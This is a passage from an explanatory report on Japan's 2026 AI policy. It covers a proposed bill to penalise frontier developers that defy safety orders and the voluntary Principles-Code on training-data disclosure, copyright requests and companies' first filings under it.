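The group calls these penalties "indirect". If a company's chatbot gave users working instructions for making a biological weapon, the company would breach its safety duty, but officials could not punish it for that alone. They would first recommend better safeguards, then order them if the company did nothing, and seek a penalty only if it defied the order. One passage of the 18 November text would have allowed a penalty for ignoring a recommendation. The fuller outline that followed later that month requires an order first, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026).

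The rules would cover companies, including foreign ones, whose AI is capable enough and is used to a certain extent by people in Japan. The group was wary of placing the same duties on a company that merely builds another developer's model into its product, such as a newspaper with a chatbot for readers, because the original provider is better placed to make the model safe. The new rules would not penalize people who use AI.

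The group has not decided where to set the capability threshold. Its papers note that the EU presumes a general-purpose model to pose systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, while California and other American states use a threshold of 10²⁶ for frontier models. One member argued that companies will need less computation over time to reach the same capability, so the government should also test what models can do.

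### Why only the most dangerous uses

The group justified this narrow scope by noting that laws for particular industries mostly regulate how people use AI, for example in a hospital or a bank, and leave developers' own tests and experiments largely uncovered. Harm from a cyberattack or a weapon could also spread too quickly for officials to wait for a complaint. The group wanted the government to be able to collect information as soon as serious harm occurs or seems likely. It concluded that concern about such harm had grown during 2026, and cited laws in California and the EU that already place duties on developers.

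The draft outline also records that the government carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses did not cooperate. It does not name the businesses or the subject of the inquiries, so it does not show how widespread non-cooperation is. Still, the finding weakens the 2025 argument that writing a duty into law would be enough to make companies follow it, at least for some companies.

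On 11 November the group heard from six companies. Anthropic's Japanese arm said that voluntary action by developers was not enough and supported clear rules and government oversight limited to developers of the most advanced models. It would accept binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish risk reports every six months. It also asked that one evaluation and one report satisfy every country, which would spare companies that sell worldwide much repeated work.

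Google was more cautious, advising against rigid rules and asking the government not to impose duties that companies would have to meet before releasing a model. It said any duty to report incidents should cover cases such as those that have actually caused serious damage in Japan, and should fit with existing reports on cyber incidents. That would keep the paperwork down, but the government would lose the early warnings the working group wants.

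SB Intuitions, which develops language models for the SoftBank group, worried that if Japan could not enforce its rules on foreign companies and servers, the rules would unfairly burden the domestic companies that obeyed them. It also wanted the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. The draft outline adopts much of what the companies asked for, including consistency with foreign rules, care with confidential information and coverage of foreign services. It does not explain how Japan would collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the country.

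The working group presented an outline of the bill on 27 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the government planned to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet, and that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The size of the penalties is uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) gives maximums of 100 million yen for companies and a year in prison for individuals, but neither the draft outline of 18 November nor the Jiji and Kyodo reports on the later version contain any amounts.

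### Copyright under the proposal

The specified risks do not include copyright, however capable the model. If the Diet passes the bill in this form, a developer could face a penalty for ignoring official questions about a possible cyberattack, but officials with questions about an illustrator's pictures could still rely only on Articles 7 and 16.

There are good arguments for leaving copyright out of a law about catastrophic harm. Copyright already has its own statute and courts that can award damages, whereas a court case after an attack on a power grid comes too late. Because models learn from so much material, a duty to report every suspected infringement could also overwhelm companies and officials.

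The proposal does not address rights holders' narrower complaint about access to information. The working group decided that voluntary answers were not reliable enough when public safety was at stake. It left copyright to existing laws and guidelines, so rights holders seeking information about training data depend mainly on what developers choose to disclose and what courts can make them produce.

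## The 2026 disclosure code for generative AI businesses

On 25 August 2026 the government adopted the Principles-Code, its main attempt so far to make AI training data more transparent without legally requiring disclosure. Businesses that accept the code publish an outline of their models and data, and answer certain questions from rights holders and users. They can decline to do any of this if they explain why.

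### From first draft to adoption

The IP study group met on 24 October 2025 for the first time in eighteen months, less than four weeks after the release of Sora 2. It soon began discussing a voluntary transparency guideline, and the secretariat presented a draft code on 12 December, according to that day's minutes.

A public consultation from 26 December to 26 January drew 2,161 comments, 99 of them from companies and other organisations. According to the secretariat's summary, some commenters wanted penalties, or a ban on services whose owners could not justify withholding information, while others thought that even a public list of participating companies would amount to compulsion. The study group held two hearings, the second on 23 April 2026, and saw a revised draft on 18 August. Members approved it in an hour and left the final wording to their chair, Toshiya Watanabe.

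The secretariat's December draft named the EU AI Act as one of its models, but the secretariat deleted the reference in August. According to the study group's minutes of 18 August 2026, it explained that the code was only soft law and that the comparison could mislead people. AI companies had already disputed the comparison at the April hearing, where a lawyer from the AI company ABEJA, speaking for eleven firms, said that only the part on training data closely matched the European rules. JEITA, the electronics industry association, found the Japanese draft stricter in many respects.

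| Matter | EU AI Act | Principles-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI, and companies that build it into public services |
| Training data | Must publish a summary | Publish an outline, or explain why not |
| Copyright | Must have a policy for following EU copyright law, including opt-outs | Publish measures to protect intellectual property, or explain why not |
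| Technical details of the model | For regulators and companies that build on the model | For the public, in outline |
| Questions about particular web pages | No equivalent duty | Principles 2 and 3 |
| Penalty | Fines | None |

The code therefore has a broader scope on paper than the EU's rules but much less force. Developers that breach the European duties can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, while those that ignore the Principles-Code risk only criticism. In August the secretariat added a passage advising people not to criticise a business immediately just because it withholds some items.

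### A narrower scope

The December draft covered anyone who supplied all or part of a generative AI system to the public. The final version leaves out contractors who handle only part of the work and researchers who offer no public service. It also leaves out systems that run only on one organisation's data and serve only that organisation or a limited group it chooses. For example, a bank's chatbot that answers only from the bank's own documents falls outside the code, even if the bank's customers use it.

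Another exemption covers industry-specific AI whose output, such as statistics to support business decisions, is very unlikely to infringe anyone's rights. It responds to manufacturers' fears that the code would cover "physical AI", the systems that run robots and machines. Tatsuhiro Ueno, who also sits on the study group, asked why a general service that reliably blocks infringing output should not be exempt too. The secretariat replied that the exemption applied only to industry-specific systems, and told another member that a wider exemption could let businesses evade the code.

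Most of the other changes also favoured businesses. The secretariat added that the code is not legally binding, that it does not force anyone to disclose trade secrets or information about safety and security, and that a reasoned claim of technical impossibility counts as an explanation. BSA, the software industry group, welcomed the first two additions and the narrower scope. Rights holders gained from the removal of an open-source software exception that people on both sides had questioned. One commenter had noted that a company could retrain an open-source model on extra data and then cite the exception to avoid questions about that data.

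The code covers foreign companies whose services people in Japan can use. In theory, it applies to OpenAI and Google in the same way as to domestic firms.

### Comply or explain

The method comes from stewardship codes, which set out how pension funds and other large investors should oversee the companies whose shares they hold. An investor either follows each principle or publishes its reason for not doing so. Clients who find the reason weak can move their money elsewhere.

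Businesses that buy AI services have some leverage over developers, which illustrators lack because they are seldom customers. One commenter in the consultation hoped these businesses would check the disclosures when choosing a supplier. Losing sales to them is probably the most likely consequence for a developer that gives a bad explanation.

To join, a business states on its website that it accepts the code and explains how it carries out each principle or why it does not. It then sends the page's address to the IP Headquarters' secretariat and, as a general rule, reviews its disclosures every year. According to the filing form, the secretariat confirms that the business is operating and that the page exists before adding it to a public list. The secretariat does not check whether the disclosures are accurate or satisfy the code, and it does not answer outsiders' questions about them.

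### What businesses publish under Principle 1

Principle 1 covers information that anyone can read without requesting it. The provisional English version of the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* lists the model's name, history, design and training method, the kinds of data used to build it, and the names and purposes of the crawlers that collected the data. The list also includes material that a system looks up while answering a question (retrieval-augmented generation).

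Businesses also report what they do to protect intellectual property, such as obeying paywalls and robots.txt, avoiding pirate sites, blocking infringing output and running a contact point for rights holders. Another measure is keeping training logs for "a certain period", for which the code cites the AI Guidelines for Business. The Recording Industry Association of Japan had wanted the code to specify what businesses should log and for how long.

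These disclosures are in outline only. In the secretariat's samples, the entry for a model's design is just "Transformer architecture", the name of the standard design for language models. ABEJA's lawyer reasonably asked what members of the public were supposed to do with that. The Japan Internet Providers Association objected that a model's architecture is technical intellectual property, though an entry as general as the sample would reveal very little of it.

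The crawler entries are more useful because an artist who runs her own site and knows a crawler's name can block it through robots.txt and search her server logs for past visits. One commenter opposed publishing the names because website operators would be able to see which company had taken their data.

### A manga artist prepares a lawsuit

Suppose a manga artist publishes her work on her own website and finds that an image generator produces characters almost identical to hers. She hires a lawyer and starts preparing a copyright suit. Under Principle 2, she or the lawyer can send the developer the page's URL and ask about the generator's training data.

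To qualify, she must show in her request that she is taking legal action or preparing to. She must also state what she will use the answer for and pledge to use it for nothing else. The request has to explain why she is asking about this page, presumably by describing the generated pictures that resemble her characters. The developer may charge a fee or limit the number of requests to prevent abuse, but not so strictly that people give up.

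A developer that follows the principle tells a site owner who asks whether its crawlers covered the site's domain, or whether data it got from a supplier came from that domain. The developer only needs to check records it can easily access. The code sets no deadline beyond a reasonable period. If a company only runs a service on someone else's model and cannot answer, it gives the site owner the name of the model's developer.

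The artist does not learn whether a particular drawing was in the training set, because a footnote excludes that question, as the secretariat confirmed in August. A yes to a question about her web pages would still help her. Yoshiyuki Tamura, a law professor on the study group, observed that courts already infer reliance from strong similarity, and that some evidence of access would make the inference much stronger. A no would be less conclusive, since the developer might have collected copies of her pages from a site that reposted them.

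The developer can also decline by saying, with grounds, that answering is technically impossible, or by saying that the answer would reveal a trade secret, though it should first consider the request sincerely and talk to the requester. If it says it has no system for handling requests, it should also say when it will have one. If it cites a clause in its terms of service that excludes such requests, it should explain why the clause exists.

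She has stronger tools in court. Once she has sued, she can put written questions to the developer under Article 163 of the Code of Civil Procedure, or ask the judge under Article 221 to order it to produce documents. If the developer defies the order, the judge may accept her account of what the documents contain. But she has to pay for a lawsuit first, and the developer can still resist producing documents that contain technical secrets.

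The lawyer Jun Okada, who sits on the study group and on the working group reviewing the AI Promotion Act, doubted that a company would volunteer evidence to someone about to sue it. The code itself tells businesses in that position to consider their legal strategy when deciding whether to do so. The secretariat answered that the AI company would not always be the defendant, and that some companies in foreign lawsuits had disclosed information voluntarily. It added that the government would have to consider legislation if the voluntary approach proved inadequate. Okada's doubt seems well founded for cases like the artist's, where she intends to sue the developer.

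### Users who find a lookalike

Principle 3 is for people who generate something and then find a similar work online. They send the developer the output, the prompt and the similar work's web address, and ask the same kind of question about the training data. They must promise not to use the answer in legal proceedings. Some respondents to the consultation did not understand why this promise was required, especially if the answer revealed that the data came from a pirate site.

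ABEJA's lawyer thought hardly anyone would need Principle 3, because a sensible user who notices a close resemblance will just not publish the picture. Tamura also considered it unnecessary. Ueno raised one case where it might matter. A user who has already published and then receives a copyright warning cannot use Principle 2, which is only for people asserting their own rights. But the pledge under Principle 3 would stop that user from relying on the answer in court, so it would offer limited help.

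### The first filings

The secretariat began accepting filings on 26 October 2026. Five businesses filed that day: Google, SB Intuitions, ABEJA, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Five Companies File on First Day of Generative AI Intellectual Property Code* (2026) compared the disclosures of the first three.

| Business | Principle 2 | Principle 3 | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
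| Google | Declines | Declines | Considers checks of individual addresses out of step with current technology |
| ABEJA | Declines | Declines | Does not hold the addresses its training data came from |
| SB Intuitions | Accepts | Accepts | Answers within the range it considers reasonable, depending on its records |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were not on the secretariat's updated list of 27 October. After one day, it was too early to treat their absence as a refusal, and the secretariat had warned that new entries could take time to appear. But OpenAI's absence was conspicuous because its Sora 2 had caused the best-known dispute of the previous year.

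Google published the general information under Principle 1 and pointed to Google-Extended, a setting that lets website operators keep their content out of its AI training. It declined to answer individual questions, saying that a model does not store its training data or the addresses the data came from, that Google has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a particular address, and that answering could expose trade secrets or security information.

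The first reason is true but beside the point, because a rights holder is asking what data went into training, and a developer could look for the answer in its collection records. The second is more relevant, but Google did not say when it might build such a system. It is unclear whether the code required it to. Businesses that merely lack a procedure must give a date, but those that show that disclosure is technically impossible need not, and nobody is responsible for deciding which description fits Google.

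ABEJA's lawyer had explained the technical problem at the April hearing. A developer typically gives its crawler the address of a site's front page, and the crawler follows links from there. Ordinary crawlers do not automatically record every page they download. Developers then throw away much of the material, perhaps half, so even a complete download log would not show what went into training. Nobody can reconstruct such records for past crawls, and keeping them in future would take a lot of storage.

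These are good reasons not to promise an answer about every page. But when Okada asked whether a developer could at least confirm that a site's domain was on its list, the lawyer said this was technically possible, leaving aside concerns about confidential know-how. The code's example is a question about a domain. In its filing, ABEJA nevertheless relies on not having the addresses, and invites people to search the part of its training data that it has made public. Yosuke Okada, ABEJA's chief executive and another member of the study group, had told colleagues in August that businesses would find the revised code easier to follow.

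SB Intuitions, the SoftBank group's language-model developer, accepted all three principles for models including Sarashina3. It set up a request form and published a policy explaining what its answers will cover and roughly how long they will take. The word "reasonable" leaves the company plenty of discretion, but its acceptance weakens the claim that developers cannot answer such questions at all.

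### Objections from both sides

Rights holders mostly supported the code and wanted it to be stronger. The commercial broadcasters' association complained that it had no legal force and no reviewer, and worried that conscientious companies would carry the burden while others ignored it. The Recording Industry Association feared that businesses would label too much a trade secret and that nobody outside could check. Book and magazine publishers rejected the argument that a lack of serious disputes made Principles 2 and 3 unnecessary, saying that individual creators don't sue because they can't afford to. Amber V (2026), in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, reported similar public scepticism about a non-binding code.

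AI companies asked why copyright deserved special treatment. ABEJA's lawyer noted that Article 30-4 already limits copyright in training, and that people with claims in other fields, including for injury or death, have to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence. The lawyer also compared an image generator to a photocopier, arguing that a user who copies a famous character with it is the one at fault. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a photocopier needs the user to supply the picture, whereas an image model that has learned from pictures of a character can reproduce it from a short description.

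The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on. The final text still refers only to the Act's "spirit". That vagueness would be a serious defect in a rule with penalties, but it matters less here because the code is voluntary. The association also found the standard for an acceptable explanation unclear and asked the government to publish good examples. The secretariat promised a list of questions and answers.

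The government gave companies most of what they wanted on secrecy but was firmer on cost. When a member from a start-up asked whether a small company could decline because it lacked the money, the secretariat said that cost alone would be hard to accept as an explanation. It reasoned that businesses have to pay to meet other social norms and should plan for this one. It said a company might have a better case if only a few firms had access to the necessary technology. However, the secretariat does not review filings, so a company that cites cost anyway will stay on the list.

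The government's main answer to rights holders was that it would watch how companies responded and revise the code. Toshiharu Furukawa, the digital minister, repeated this on 23 October, three days before filings opened.

### Payment, voices and the newspapers' suits

Disclosure under the code does not compensate rights holders. At the April hearing, the publishers asked for AI developers to train on their works only under licence, which the code does not address. Their book association has set up a working group on how contracts with authors should deal with AI and what publishers should check before supplying content to AI companies. The government's plans for payment are the compensation frameworks and paid-data trials in the June 2026 programme.

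A private company, note, moved faster. On 18 November the article-publishing platform announced that it would pay writers according to how often generative AI drew on their posts when answering questions. AdverTimes (2026) reported that ordinary users would qualify, even if they refused to let AI train on their work. Use in answers is easier to measure than one article's contribution to a trained model.

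Voice imitation also remains largely outside the code. The Recording Industry Association had asked that the code mention publicity rights, which protect the commercial value of a famous person's identity. Principle 2 does cover "legally protected interests" in works that include sound, so a voice actor preparing a lawsuit could arguably ask whether a developer had collected recordings from a particular site. But the code does not settle when imitating a voice is unlawful. The June programme leaves that question to the relevant ministries and agencies.

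The newspapers have gone to court instead. The Yomiuri group sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025, and the Asahi and the Nikkei filed a joint suit later that month. Each of the three sought about 2.2 billion yen, alleging that Perplexity had copied its articles without permission to answer users' questions. The broadcasters described the same commercial problem to the study group, saying that people read the AI's answer and never visit the site that paid for the reporting, which then loses advertising income.

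Both suits were pending when Chambers published its 2026 guide. They concern articles that an AI system retrieves and summarises, so the judges may not need to say much about ordinary training. But a ruling on how much of an article an AI service may copy and show would bind Perplexity, and other companies would have to take it seriously whether or not they had accepted the Principles-Code.
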